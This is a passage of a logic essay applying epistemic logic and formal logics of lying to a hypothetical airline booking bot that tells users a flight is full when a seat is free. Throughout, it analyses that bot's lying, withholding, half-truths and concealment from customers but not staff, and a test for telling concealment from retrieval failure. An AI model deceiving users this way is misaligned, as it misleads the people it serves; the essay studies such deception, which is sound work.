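In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern add a measure of plausibility and define an agent as believing φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. One simple measure gives each state a degree of surprise, where 0 means unsurprising. A sentence is as surprising as the least surprising state in which it is true. Suppose the user gives the honest states degree 0 and the denying states degree 1. After he hears "full", the least surprising state with a full flight is "honest, full", with degree 0. The only remaining state with a free seat is "denying, free", with degree 1. He therefore believes ¬p, and if the actual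 state is "denying, free", his belief is false. Friedman and Halpern show that belief defined this way obeys KD45 under two natural assumptions about how plausibility and knowledge interact.

A suspicious user might rank the states differently, giving both "denying, free" and "denying, full" degree 0, so he believes neither p nor ¬p. He has heard the same words as the trusting user and knows the same facts, but the bot has not deceived him. So whether the denial produces a false belief depends on how the user ranks the states, which the database doesn't record. If the system includes both trusting and suspicious users and the bot cannot tell them apart, the bot knows that the user doesn't know about the seat, but it doesn't know that he has a false belief.

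Users have a natural reason to be trusting. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* gives the example of an agent that diagnoses faults and considers a situation more plausible the fewer components have failed. As long as everything the agent observes is consistent with no failures, it believes that all the components work. A user who thinks of a denying bot as a faulty one will reason in the same way. A properly working bot would also reply "full" if the flight were full, so the reply gives him no reason to suspect a fault.

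### One wrong reading in a hundred

Now suppose that one database reading in a hundred is wrong. Each of the four states splits in two, depending on whether the reading is right. When a denying bot has a 1 in its seat column, either a seat is free and the reading is right, or the flight is full and the reading is wrong. Since p is false in the second case, the bot no longer knows p. No bot in this system ever knows whether a seat is free, and no user can learn it from one, even if the bot is honest and the database makes no mistakes that day.

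Even one wrong reading in a billion would mean the bot doesn't know there is a seat, because the definition covers every possible state, however rare. The bot still knows that its database lists a seat as free. With a perfect database, it would also know that there is one.

This affects what we can accuse the bot of. The concealment formula fails because its first part is $K_b p$, and Caminada's formula for lying fails because it also uses K. The traditional definition of lying uses B, and we can still ascribe belief to the bot if we rank wrong readings as more surprising than right ones. Friedman and Halpern also mention an alternative on which believing φ means giving it a probability close to 1. On that account, the bot's belief depends on how common free seats are as well as on the error rate. If half of all flights have a free seat, the probability of a free seat given a 1 in the column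 is 0.99. If only one flight in ten has a free seat, then 9.9% of all readings are correct 1s and 0.9% are false 1s, and the probability falls to about 0.92.

Theorists of fault-tolerant computing have reached a more drastic version of this result. They study "byzantine" components, which may do anything, including record events that never happened. *Fire!* (2021) cites a proof that, in asynchronous systems where such faults are possible, no agent can ever know that a particular event took place. Nor can an agent know that it is working correctly. It cannot rule out being a "brain in a vat" whose entire record of events is false. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) points out that the mere possibility of these faults has this effect, even on agents that work perfectly.

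*Communication Modalities* (2024) responds by making knowledge relative to the agent's correctness, and treats the result as a form of belief. The booking bot then knows that *if* its reading is right, a seat is free. This is probably close to what engineers mean when they say that the bot knows about the seat. But it is a weaker claim than $K_b p$ and can be true even when the flight is full.

### Alice, Bob and honest messages

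Every system obeys the S5 axioms, but some states of knowledge that the axioms allow may be impossible to reach in a given system. The example in Fagin and colleagues' 1986 paper concerns two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe their environment and then exchange messages. Let p now be "It is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether it is raining. But she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob doesn't know that it isn't:

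$¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A((p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p))$

Three worlds are enough to show that S5 allows this. Suppose it rains in $v_1$ and $v_3$ but not in $v_2$. Alice cannot tell $v_1$ from $v_2$, and Bob cannot tell $v_2$ from $v_3$, but each can tell every other pair apart. The formula is true in $v_1$ because Alice considers only $v_1$ and $v_2$ possible there. In $v_1$ Bob knows it is raining, and in $v_2$ he cannot exclude rain.

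Yet the robots can never reach this state of knowledge. Suppose it is not raining. Then neither Alice nor Bob knows that it isn't. If Bob tells Alice "I don't know that it is raining", she can work out that it is not, because Bob would have known if it were. They would have discovered a fact about the weather just by talking, when neither had any knowledge of it beforehand. That is impossible, so it must be raining. But this argument works in every state in which Alice has the same information, so she knows it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

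The three-world model is wrong because it leaves out a world. In $v_2$, Alice's observations are compatible with rain, and so are Bob's. If they looked at the weather independently, it could also be raining while both of them made exactly these observations. Alice cannot rule out this extra world, in which it is raining and Bob does not know it. Once the world is included, she no longer has the knowledge that the formula ascribes to her.

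Fagin and colleagues prove that such states cannot arise when three conditions all hold: the components never forget anything, they begin with independent observations of the environment, and the environment does not affect how their states change after that. If any one of these conditions fails, every state of knowledge that S5 allows can arise in some system. Suppose p is "the line between us is working", and Alice sends Bob a greeting over a working line. Bob receives it and knows p. Alice doesn't know whether it arrived, but she does know that if the line were down, Bob could not tell whether it was down or she had sent nothing. She is now in the "unreachable" state. Forgetting also makes such states possible, and real programs normally forget, since a machine with finite memory cannot in general store everything it has received.

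The robots in the example also send only honest messages, meaning that a robot sends the message φ only if it knows φ. The argument about the weather uses this assumption when Alice believes what Bob tells her. The general theorem does not need the assumption, because its model contains only changes of state and no messages as such.

A rule of honest messages would exclude the case we care about, in which the booking bot deceives a user. A bot in the state "denying, free" knows that there is a seat, so the rule would forbid it to send "full". The bot could then send "full" only in the states "honest, full" and "denying, full", so a user who received that reply would *know* that the flight was full. In general, a hearer who knows that the rule is in force would come to know whatever a message states, and nobody could form a false belief by accepting a message.

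The rule excludes much more than lies. A bot with a stale database doesn't know that the flight is full, so it could not report this by mistake, and a bot that had never checked its database could not say anything about the seat. If one reading in a hundred is wrong, even an honest bot could say only what its database lists. The rule still permits silence about the seat and true but misleading replies, such as the one about rows 1 to 30. To represent lies, a logic has to allow agents to send messages they don't know to be true, as later logics of lying do.

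### Knowledge without access

In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) call their notion of knowledge external. A designer uses it to reason about the system from outside, or from what Sergot calls a "bird's eye" view, but a process cannot answer questions on the basis of it. Fagin and colleagues therefore speak of "ascribing" knowledge, and they find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

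This is a serious limitation if we want to find out whether a bot is hiding something. The four-state model specifies only that the denying policy replies "full" whatever the database lists. A program that loads the seat data into memory and then prints a fixed text fits this description. By the definition, it knows that a seat is free and that the user doesn't know this. Unlike the information-based definition, McCarthy's criteria would distinguish this program from one that keeps the seat for loyalty members, because only the second program acts on the seat data. One remedy is algorithmic knowledge, which requires the program to have a procedure that answers "yes" when asked about the fact.

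Halpern and Moses describe the extreme case of a processor whose view never changes, so that it cannot tell any two situations apart. It still knows every fact that is true throughout the system. By this definition, if every flight in the model has a free seat, a brick in the airline's lobby knows that flight 12 has one. Information-based knowledge lacks the economy of McCarthy's criteria. It stays within reason because the modeller includes enough possibilities for most facts to be false in at least one of them.

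### Which runs, and how much memory?

The choice of runs can therefore change what a component knows without any change to the component. We have already seen the bot lose its knowledge of the seat when we admitted wrong readings. The user's case is similar:

- If the modeller includes only honest bots, a user who hears "full" knows that the flight is full. Should the airline then install a denying bot, the actual situation is not in the model at all, and the user's "knowledge" is a mistake.
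- If the modeller includes only denying bots, every user knows that the bot is denying, since this is true in every state. No user would then have any reason to believe the reply.
- A user can be taken in only if the model includes both kinds of bot and ranks the honest one as more plausible.

An engineer can defend a choice of runs by citing the specification or the kinds of failure the hardware is known to have. But two engineers may reasonably disagree about whether to include a fault that happens once in ten years. One would then say that the bot knew about the seat and the other that it did not, and inspecting the bot's memory would not settle the dispute. "The bot knows p" is better read as short for "the bot knows p in a system where only these failures can happen".

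The modeller also decides how much of the component's past to count. Halpern and Moses let knowledge depend on a "view", which can be the component's complete history of messages, its present local state, or just the contents of its memory. A component may forget things if the view is its present state, but never if it is the complete history. Suppose that the bot reads the 1, applies the denying policy, and overwrites the 1 with the word "full" before it replies. Its local state when it replies is the same as it would have been on a full flight. So when the bot denies that a seat is free, it knows that one is free according to its complete history, but not according to its local state.

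This matters in practice because an airline could have the bot erase the seat data for this purpose. The bot's present state is relevant to whether it could correct its reply when the user asks again. Its history seems more relevant to how the false reply came about, because the bot had the information when it selected the reply.

Agents built on language models make the choice harder. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) models such an agent's state as two parts. One is an append-only log of evidence, such as transaction records, which is identical in all correct copies of the agent. The other consists of the agent's own summaries, plans, retrieved documents and inferences, which can differ between copies. Suppose the log records a free seat, but the agent wrote in its summary that the flight is full. The agent knows that a seat is free if its local state includes the log and the log is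 reliable, but not if we count only the summaries. If it answers from its summary, it makes an honest mistake in any ordinary sense, even though its complete state includes the truth.

### Is it the bot that knows, or the company?

So far we have treated the bot as a single component. But the definition applies equally to a gate, a program, a data centre or a whole airline, and the modeller decides where one agent ends and the next begins. Dividing the denying bot into three parts shows how much this choice matters. A *reader* looks up the seat. A *switch* passes on the reader's result in its honest position, and sends "full" whatever the result in its denying position. A *messenger* passes the resulting word to the user. In the state "denying, free", the parts know different things.

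| Component | States it cannot rule out | Knows a seat is free? | Knows the user doesn't know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | honest, free; denying, free | Yes | No |
| Switch | denying, free; denying, full | No | Yes |
| Messenger | honest, full; denying, free; denying, full | No | Yes |

The reader doesn't know that the user is ignorant, because an honest switch would have passed the information on. The switch knows that the user has learned nothing definite about the seat, but it has no information about the seat itself. The messenger, the only part that communicates with the user, knows no more about the seat than he does. So the concealment formula, which was true of the bot as a whole, is false of each of its parts.

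Distributed knowledge is what the parts know together. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. In an example from *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan, though neither of them knows it. Formally, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every global state that no member can rule out. The reader cannot rule out "honest, free" and "denying, free", and the switch cannot rule out "denying, free" and "denying, full". Only "denying, free" is on both lists, so the reader and the switch have distributed knowledge that a seat is free and that the reply is false.

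Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is what a single agent would know if its view combined all the members' views. So "the bot knows" and "the parts of the bot have distributed knowledge" describe the same fact. We can also extend the boundary beyond the bot. If the reader belongs to a separate company that runs the reservation system, then the airline's bot doesn't know about the seat but the two companies' combined system does, although no computer has gained or lost any information.

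One could object that distributed knowledge is too weak to count as knowing, because the members of a group may never combine their information. Halpern and Moses rank it below the state in which some member knows the fact, and they call moving from the first to the second "fact discovery". This takes communication, as when a program collects reports from several processors to detect that they are all waiting for each other. If a company's system must take this step to count as knowing something, then the bot with three parts does not know that its reply is false, because the reader's information never gets past the switch.

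How the machine is built sometimes settles the question. Halpern and Moses note that if all the components share one memory and we base their knowledge on its contents, then every member knows whatever the group has distributed knowledge of. A messenger that shares the reader's memory therefore knows about the seat wherever we draw the boundary. If the components have separate memories and communicate over a network, the group can know things that individual components don't, and an accusation that "the bot knew" should name the component.

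The components can also be people. Suppose a manager set the switch to the denying position in March. She knows that the bot turns users away whether or not there are seats, but she has never heard of this flight. The reader knows about the seat but not about the manager's decision. Together they have distributed knowledge that this user has received a false answer, though neither knows it alone.

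## Can a program know a fact it cannot work out or report?

Suppose the booking bot stores the number 8051 as a customer's reservation code. Since 8051 is 83 × 97, the stored number is 83 × 97 in every global state where the bot's memory contains 8051. By the information-based definition, the bot therefore knows that its stored number is 83 × 97, even if it cannot multiply or factor numbers.

Under the standard semantics, agents know every logical consequence of what they know and every sentence that is true in all possible worlds. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*. The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 is true in all possible worlds, so even a bot that has never stored the number counts as knowing the equation. We can drop axioms T, 4 and 5 by changing the relation between worlds, but *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) points out that no change to the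 relation removes omniscience.

The same problem can arise if the airline encrypts the passenger list for flight 12 with a public key and gives the bot the encrypted file and the public key, but not the secret key needed to read the file. Only one list fits this file and public key, so the same people are on the list in every global state in which the bot has both. The bot therefore knows, in the information-based sense, that Maria Lopez is on the flight, although it has no practical way of finding her name. If the airline had instead used a random key as long as the list, and used it only once, every list of that length would fit the file, and the bot would not know whether Maria Lopez was on the flight.

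The two examples are related because in RSA, a widely used public-key system, anyone who can factor a certain public number can compute the secret key. If that number were 8051, a bot that could factor it could read the list. Real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits.

### Implicit and explicit belief

In 1984 Hector Levesque proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. Roughly, an agent's explicit beliefs are those it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs are whatever follows from them. He defined both kinds using a set of *situations* that represents the agent's beliefs. Situations are like possible worlds, except that a sentence can be both true and false in a situation, or neither.

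- The agent explicitly believes φ if φ is true in every situation in the set.
- The agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every ordinary possible world that is compatible with some situation in the set.

For example, suppose the bot explicitly believes that a passenger has cancelled, and also that either no passenger has cancelled or a seat is free. It follows that a seat is free, so the bot implicitly believes this. But there can be a situation in which "a passenger has cancelled" is both true and false, and "a seat is free" is not true. Both of the bot's explicit beliefs are true in that situation, so the bot's set can contain it. If it does, the bot does not explicitly believe that a seat is free.

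If the bot's beliefs include the rules of arithmetic and of the cipher, it implicitly believes that its number is 83 × 97 and that Maria Lopez is on the flight, but it need not believe either explicitly. That seems right for a bot that can neither factor nor decrypt. But Levesque's definition doesn't refer to what the program can do, so the same set of situations could also describe a bot that has a factoring routine and the secret key but hasn't used them yet.

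The logic does have a computational advantage. According to Halpern, Moses and Vardi in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, a computer can check in polynomial time whether explicit belief in one sentence guarantees explicit belief in another, if both are in a certain standard form. A database that answered "yes" only when this check succeeded would never wrongly report that something followed, though it would miss some consequences.

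### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern took a different approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, whose full version appeared in 1988. They kept ordinary possible worlds and gave each agent, in each world, a set of sentences it is *aware* of. Writing $A_i φ$ for "agent i is aware of φ", they defined explicit knowledge as

$X_i φ = K_i φ ∧ A_i φ$

The agent explicitly knows φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible and φ is in its awareness set. It can be aware of φ and of φ → ψ without being aware of ψ, so it need not explicitly know every consequence of what it explicitly knows.

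How the definition applies to our two examples depends on what "aware" means. On one common reading, an agent is aware of every sentence made up of concepts it has. A bot that has the numbers 8051, 83 and 97 and the concept of a product is then aware of the sentence "my number is 83 × 97". Since it also implicitly knows this sentence, it explicitly knows it, even if it cannot multiply. Similarly, if it has the concepts of Maria Lopez and of being on flight 12, it explicitly knows that she is on the flight. On this reading, the awareness requirement excludes only facts that involve concepts the bot lacks.

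Alternatively, we could include in the awareness set only sentences whose truth the bot can determine. The bot without a factoring routine or a key would then lack explicit knowledge in both cases, and a bot with them would have it. We get the results we want, but only because we worked out what each bot could do before we wrote down its awareness set.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi made the agent's abilities part of the model. They divide an agent's local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. When the algorithm receives a sentence φ and the data, it must eventually stop and answer "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows φ. The symbol X now stands for algorithmic knowledge:

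$X_i φ$ is true exactly when $A(φ, ℓ)$ = "Yes", where A and ℓ are agent i's present algorithm and data.

This definition allows an algorithm to answer "Yes" to everything, so Halpern and colleagues describe X as really a notion of belief. They call an algorithm *sound* if, in every global state in which the agent uses it, $K_i φ$ is true whenever it answers "Yes" to φ and false whenever it answers "No". If the agent's algorithm is sound, a "Yes" implies information-based knowledge ($X_i φ → K_i φ$, by the definition of soundness), which in turn implies that φ is true ($K_i φ → φ$, by axiom T). The reverse implication, from K to X, also requires that the algorithm never answer "?". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound.

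Whether an algorithm is sound depends on the system as well as the code. Suppose a bot answers "Yes" to "a seat is free" whenever it reads a 1 in the database. If the database is sometimes wrong, the bot's algorithm is not sound. Halpern and Pucella treat such an unreliable "Yes" as evidence for the fact.

In the 8051 example, a bot with no arithmetic answers "?" when we ask whether its number is 83 × 97, so it lacks algorithmic knowledge of that fact. A bot with a multiplication routine can multiply the two numbers, compare the result with 8051, and answer "Yes". But the same bot may be unable to find the factors itself if we ask whether 8051 is prime. A program can therefore have algorithmic knowledge of a fact it couldn't come up with on its own, as long as it can confirm the fact when someone suggests it.

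In the other example, the bot without the secret key answers "?" when we ask about Maria Lopez, while a bot with the key and a decryption routine answers "Yes". Halpern and colleagues note that we can count the key either as data or as part of the algorithm. This choice does not change the bot's answer.

### Failing to retrieve and withholding

Suppose a user asks whether Maria Lopez is on flight 12, and the bot replies that it cannot help. If the bot doesn't have the key to the encrypted passenger list, it could not retrieve the answer, so it is not withholding anything, though the airline may be by not giving it the key. But if the bot decrypts the list, finds her name and gives the same reply to keep the user from learning she is on the flight, it is withholding the fact, perhaps for good privacy reasons. Information-based knowledge cannot distinguish these cases, because the bot has data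 that determine the answer in both.

The same problem arises with the user's knowledge. Suppose the airline sends the user a file that lists every free seat, encrypted with a public key that the user has. The user now has information-based knowledge that a seat is free. The formula for concealment, $K_b p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_b ¬K_u p$, is then false, as if the airline had simply told the user about the seat. With algorithmic knowledge the formula becomes

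$X_b p ∧ ¬X_u p ∧ X_b ¬X_u p$

The encrypted file no longer counts as telling the user, because the user cannot read it. The third part now requires more of the bot, which needs a procedure for determining whether the user can work out p. Many simple booking programs would have a procedure for determining facts about seats but not for determining what users can work out.

Algorithmic knowledge of a fact is still not quite enough for an agent to count as withholding it. Halpern and Pucella suggest reading $X_i φ$ as saying that the agent's algorithm *would* answer "Yes" if it ran. A bot can therefore have algorithmic knowledge of a seat it has never looked up. For example, its customer page might always print "full" while a working lookup routine in the same program goes unused. The bot has retrieved nothing, and the seat did not affect its reply.

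It seems better to say that a bot withholds a fact only if it has retrieved the fact, or has avoided retrieving it so that it has nothing to report. A bot would be doing the second if it skipped the lookup only for customers the airline wants to turn away.

Programmers use "know" in a similarly restricted way when they say that a sender stops once it "knows" its message has arrived. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, the sender receives a message that a third process could only have sent after the sender's own message arrived. The sender now has enough information to stop, but it keeps sending because its program only checks for an acknowledgement, which nobody would call pretending not to know.

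### One fact, two wordings

A program can sometimes retrieve a fact when a question is worded one way but not another. Suppose the bot's database lists flights by number, and flight 12 is the morning flight to Boston. When a user asks about seats on flight 12, the bot finds the entry and replies that a seat is free. When a user asks about the morning flight to Boston, the bot searches a "route" field that an engineer forgot to fill in, finds no match, and replies that the flight is full.

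Let p be "there is a seat on flight 12" and q be "there is a seat on the morning flight to Boston". If flight 12 is the morning flight to Boston in every run of the system, then p and q are true in the same global states, so the bot has information-based knowledge of both or of neither. But it can have algorithmic knowledge of p and not of q, because its algorithm works on the sentence rather than on the set of states in which the sentence is true.

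In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz distinguishes two explanations for such failures in people. Someone may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, because they don't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. They lack information about words. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves may lack no information. You could explain the mate to them using only moves they already knew were possible. Schwarz calls this a problem "of access, not ignorance", and lists a poorly indexed database among the possible causes.

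Either explanation could apply to the bot. If the timetable varies between runs and the bot has no copy of it, the bot is ignorant of which flight the user means and lacks even information-based knowledge of q. If the bot has the timetable but its route search doesn't use it, the problem is access. The bot isn't withholding the seat in either case, because its search for this question didn't find the seat.

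To tell whether a bot has failed to find the seat or is hiding it, we can separately vary how the question is worded and who asks it. Suppose a concealing bot, which can search both ways, hides the seat from customers but not from staff.

| Question | Failing bot, to a customer | Failing bot, to staff | Concealing bot, to a customer | Concealing bot, to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By flight number | "free" | "free" | "full" | "free" |
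| By route | "full" | "full" | "full" | "free" |

The failing bot's replies depend on how the question is worded, while the concealing bot's depend on who is asking. A more careful concealing bot could hide the seat only from customers who ask by route, so customers could not tell it from the failing bot. Staff still could, because only the concealing bot would report the seat when they asked by route. The test cannot detect an airline that deliberately left the route field empty, knowing that most customers ask by route. In that case the bot really does fail to find the seat, and the airline is hiding it.

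The failing bot would mislead fewer people if it replied that it didn't know. But a program that doesn't explicitly know a fact may not explicitly know that it doesn't. In the awareness logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), explicit knowledge obeys axioms T and 4 but not axiom 5, under which an agent that doesn't know a fact knows that it doesn't know it. The bot treats an empty search result as a full flight, so it has no record that anything went wrong.

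### Who decides what the agent is aware of?

A common objection to awareness models is that the modeller can freely choose the awareness set, the set of sentences the agent is aware of. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, present a proof that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. In this model, the agent considers no worlds possible, so every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds it considers possible, and the list serves as the awareness set.

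S5 blocks this trick by requiring the agent to consider the actual world possible. Whatever the agent knows must then be true, but Halpern and Pucella prove that no other general principle about knowledge remains. If a customer and an airline disagree about whether the bot explicitly knew about a seat, each can choose an awareness set that supports their side. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani rejects the idea that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness and proposes a different semantics.

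Halpern and Pucella accept that anyone who uses an awareness model has to explain where the awareness set comes from, but they give an example in which it helps to leave out the agent's algorithm. Alice wants to know how likely it is that an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted her message. She doesn't know what method Eve uses, and it doesn't matter to her. She can include some worlds in which Eve is aware of the contents and others in which Eve is not, and assign probabilities to them.

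If we know the agent's algorithm and it is sound, we can use it to define the awareness set. Halpern and colleagues count the agent as aware of φ when its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" to φ. Algorithmic knowledge is then the same as implicit knowledge plus awareness. If the algorithm answers "Yes", the agent is aware of φ and, because the algorithm is sound, implicitly knows it. If the agent is aware of φ and implicitly knows it, the algorithm must answer "Yes", because a sound algorithm cannot answer "No" to something the agent knows. The awareness set is then no more arbitrary than our choice of algorithm.

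### Which procedure, and how much computation?

That choice can be disputed too. Halpern and colleagues consider two trivial algorithms, one that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No". For any fact, one of them correctly answers whether the agent knows it, and any computer can run both. The agent must therefore also know which algorithm to use, so they require the algorithm to be part of the agent's local state. For the booking bot, we can check this by reading the code. It is harder to check for a language model, because a probe that reads a fact from the model's internal activity is the researchers' procedure, and the model itself may have nothing like it.

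We also have to decide how much computation to allow. A bot that looks for factors of 8051 by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, succeeds at the 23rd division, when it reaches 83. Another bot might use Fermat's method, which looks for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares. It succeeds on the first attempt, since 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). If we allow ten attempts, only the second bot can find the factors, although both store the same number. Halpern and Pucella similarly acknowledge that, on the algorithmic account, "Alice knows that this number is prime" has to mean that she knows it as tested by a particular algorithm.

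*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* proposes a notion of "feasible" explicit knowledge, which an agent computes with an efficient procedure, such as one that runs in polynomial time. A polynomial-time limit is useful for comparing general methods, but it does not determine how much computation to allow for a single number such as 8051, because it restricts only how fast the work grows as numbers get longer.

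For the booking bot, the time it has to reply is a more natural limit. We can then take "the bot knew" to mean that its installed routines would have answered "Yes" within that time, which an engineer can test by running them. Halpern and colleagues similarly let the modeller set the length of a time step. An algorithm must finish within one step, so the modeller has to spread a longer computation over several. A slow bot therefore comes to know the factors later than a fast one.

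This limit is harder to apply to an AI agent that can write and run its own code. Such an agent may have no factoring routine when the user asks about 8051, but could write one in a few seconds. The definition allows for this, since an agent's algorithm can change as it receives new information. If the agent replies without trying that it cannot factor the number, it has not retrieved the factors and then hidden them. Whether it is withholding them depends on why it did not try.

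## What must a deceiver know or believe in the logics of lying?

A definition of withholding or lying has to mention what an agent intends as well as what it knows or believes. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) combine belief, intention and communication in a logic called BIC. They count robots and computer programs as agents alongside people, so their definitions apply directly to the booking bot.

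### Belief, intention and communication

Let a be a speaker and h a hearer. BIC has three operators and none for knowledge:

- $B_a φ$ means that a believes φ.
- $I_a φ$ means that a intends φ to be true.
- $C_{ah} φ$ means that a communicates φ to h, in words or by any other means.

Each operator has its own relation between possible worlds. Belief obeys KD45, while intention and communication obey only axioms K and D. An agent therefore communicates everything that follows from its message, and it never intends or communicates a contradiction. Further axioms connect the operators:

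- Agents are right about their own intentions and messages. If a intends φ, it believes that it does, and if it doesn't, it believes that it doesn't. The same goes for communicating φ.
- Agents speak on purpose and keep silent on purpose: $C_{ah}φ → I_aC_{ah}φ$ and $¬C_{ah}φ → I_a¬C_{ah}φ$.

The axiom about silence is surprisingly strong. An honest bot that nobody has asked about flight 12 has not told anyone about the free seat, so by this axiom it intends not to tell them. The same is true of every other entry in its database. Intended silence is therefore not enough for withholding, and the definition must also include an intention about the hearer.

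| Act | Definition | The booking bot |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | $C_{ah}σ ∧ B_aσ$ | It finds no seat and says that the flight is full |
| Lie | $C_{ah}σ ∧ B_a¬σ ∧ I_aB_hσ$ | It finds a seat and says that the flight is full, intending the user to believe this |
| Bullshit | $C_{ah}σ ∧ ¬B_aσ ∧ ¬B_a¬σ$ | It says that the flight is full without having looked |
| Withholding | $¬C_{ah}σ ∧ B_aσ ∧ I_a¬B_hσ$ | It finds a seat and declines to discuss availability, intending the user not to believe that there is one |

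A half-truth has a statement σ that the speaker believes and a conclusion δ that the speaker believes is false. In the bot's case, σ is "rows 1 to 30 have sold out" and δ is "the flight is full". The bot tells the user σ and intends him to believe it. It believes he takes σ to imply δ, and it does not believe he already accepts δ. It intends him to believe δ and does not tell him that δ is false. Of the five definitions, only this one requires the speaker to have beliefs about the hearer's beliefs. The lie requires an intention about the hearer's beliefs, and bullshit requires neither.

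Lying and telling half-truths both involve withholding information, though a bot can withhold information without doing either. A bot that lies that the flight is full also withholds the fact that a seat is free. By axiom D, it cannot communicate both "full" and its negation, and if it intends the user to believe one, it intends him not to believe the other. A bot that tells a half-truth likewise withholds the negation of the false conclusion.

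Sakama and colleagues also prove that an agent who communicates a sentence and intends the hearer to believe it is either sincere, lying or bullshitting, because the agent must believe the sentence, believe its negation, or believe neither. The theorem doesn't cover messages sent without that intention. On the simplest reading of the booking bot, it sends the word "full" only because doing so ends the request. The bot on this reading says something it believes to be false, but it is not lying, bullshitting or withholding as BIC defines them, and BIC has no term for what it does.

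Sometimes a liar cannot expect anyone to believe the statement. Suppose a crime boss discovers that a member of his gang is an undercover agent and tells him that the gang has no informants. The boss can only intend the agent to think that the *boss* believes this. Sakama and colleagues therefore give a second definition of lying, with $I_aB_hB_aσ$ in place of $I_aB_hσ$. The booking bot would fit this definition if the user were a flight attendant who could see the empty seat. The bot could still tell her that the flight is full to make her think its data were out of date, and so conceal that it was turning people away.

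### Why no agent can sincerely say "it's full, and I don't believe it"

The sentence "The flight is full, and I do not believe that it is full" is consistent, since it is true of any bot that has not checked a full flight. Philosophers call sentences of this form Moore sentences, and Sakama and colleagues prove that no agent in BIC can communicate one sincerely.

1. If the bot is sincere, it believes what it says, so $B_b(σ ∧ ¬B_bσ)$.
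2. An agent that believes a conjunction believes both parts, so $B_bσ$ and $B_b¬B_bσ$.
3. By axiom 4, $B_bσ$ implies $B_bB_bσ$.
4. By axiom D, $B_b¬B_bσ$ implies $¬B_bB_bσ$, which contradicts step 3.

The bot can still *lie* with a Moore sentence if it believes that a seat is free and intends the user to accept both halves. It cannot lie with one in the crime boss's way, because that requires intending the user to think that the bot believes the sentence, and no agent can believe a Moore sentence.

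The proof needs axiom 4, which a real program may violate. Suppose the bot reads seat data from one table and answers questions about its own beliefs from another, which it updates only on the hour. If the flight fills up at 12:05, then until 1:00 the bot would report both that the flight is full and that it has no belief that the flight is full. If both tables count as the bot's beliefs, both reports would be sincere.

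### A lie as an event

BIC describes a single moment. It can express the bot's intention that the user should believe the flight is full, but not how the reply changes the user's beliefs. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as an event that turns one possible-worlds model into another. It leaves out intention and distinguishes three kinds of announcement by what the speaker believes beforehand. An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if the speaker believes ¬φ, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. The belief condition for bluffing is the same as the one for bullshit in BIC.

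All three kinds of announcement have the same effect on a hearer who accepts them. They delete all the hearer's links to worlds where the speaker does not believe φ, and leave the speaker's own links unchanged.

We can apply this to the two-world model from the beginning, where a seat is free in $w_1$ and the flight is full in $w_2$. The bot can tell the worlds apart and the user cannot. The actual world is $w_1$, but the bot announces that the flight is full. The bot believes this only in $w_2$, so the announcement removes the user's links to $w_1$.

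| Links | Before the lie | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Bot, from $w_1$ | $w_1$ | $w_1$ |
| Bot, from $w_2$ | $w_2$ | $w_2$ |
| User, from $w_1$ | $w_1$, $w_2$ | $w_2$ |
| User, from $w_2$ | $w_1$, $w_2$ | $w_2$ |

In $w_1$ the bot still believes a seat is free ($B_b p$). The user now believes the flight is full ($B_u ¬p$) and that the bot believes so too ($B_u B_b ¬p$). The bot believes its lie has worked ($B_b B_u ¬p$). The user's relation no longer links $w_1$ to itself, so axiom T fails for him. His state used to obey S5 and now obeys only KD45.

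This works because the user had no prior opinion. If he had already believed, from another website, that the seat was free, his only links would have been to $w_1$. The announcement would have deleted them all, and an agent with no links trivially believes every sentence. Van Ditmarsch therefore offers two alternatives. The hearer can ignore an announcement that conflicts with his beliefs, or he can revise his beliefs to make room for it, which requires a ranking of worlds by plausibility. A user who rejects the reply will take the bot to be mistaken if he believes that it believes the flight is full, and to be lying if he believes that it believes a seat is free.

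van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, use a simpler model in which the speaker is an observer outside the system. They replace the condition "the speaker believes that p is false" with "p is false". Such a speaker is never mistaken and never uncertain, so he can lie but cannot bluff. This suits a narrator better than a bot. If an outsider announced in our model that the bot believes the flight is full, and everyone accepted it, the bot would lose its own link to $w_1$ as well. The liar has to be inside the model, with links that the lie doesn't affect.

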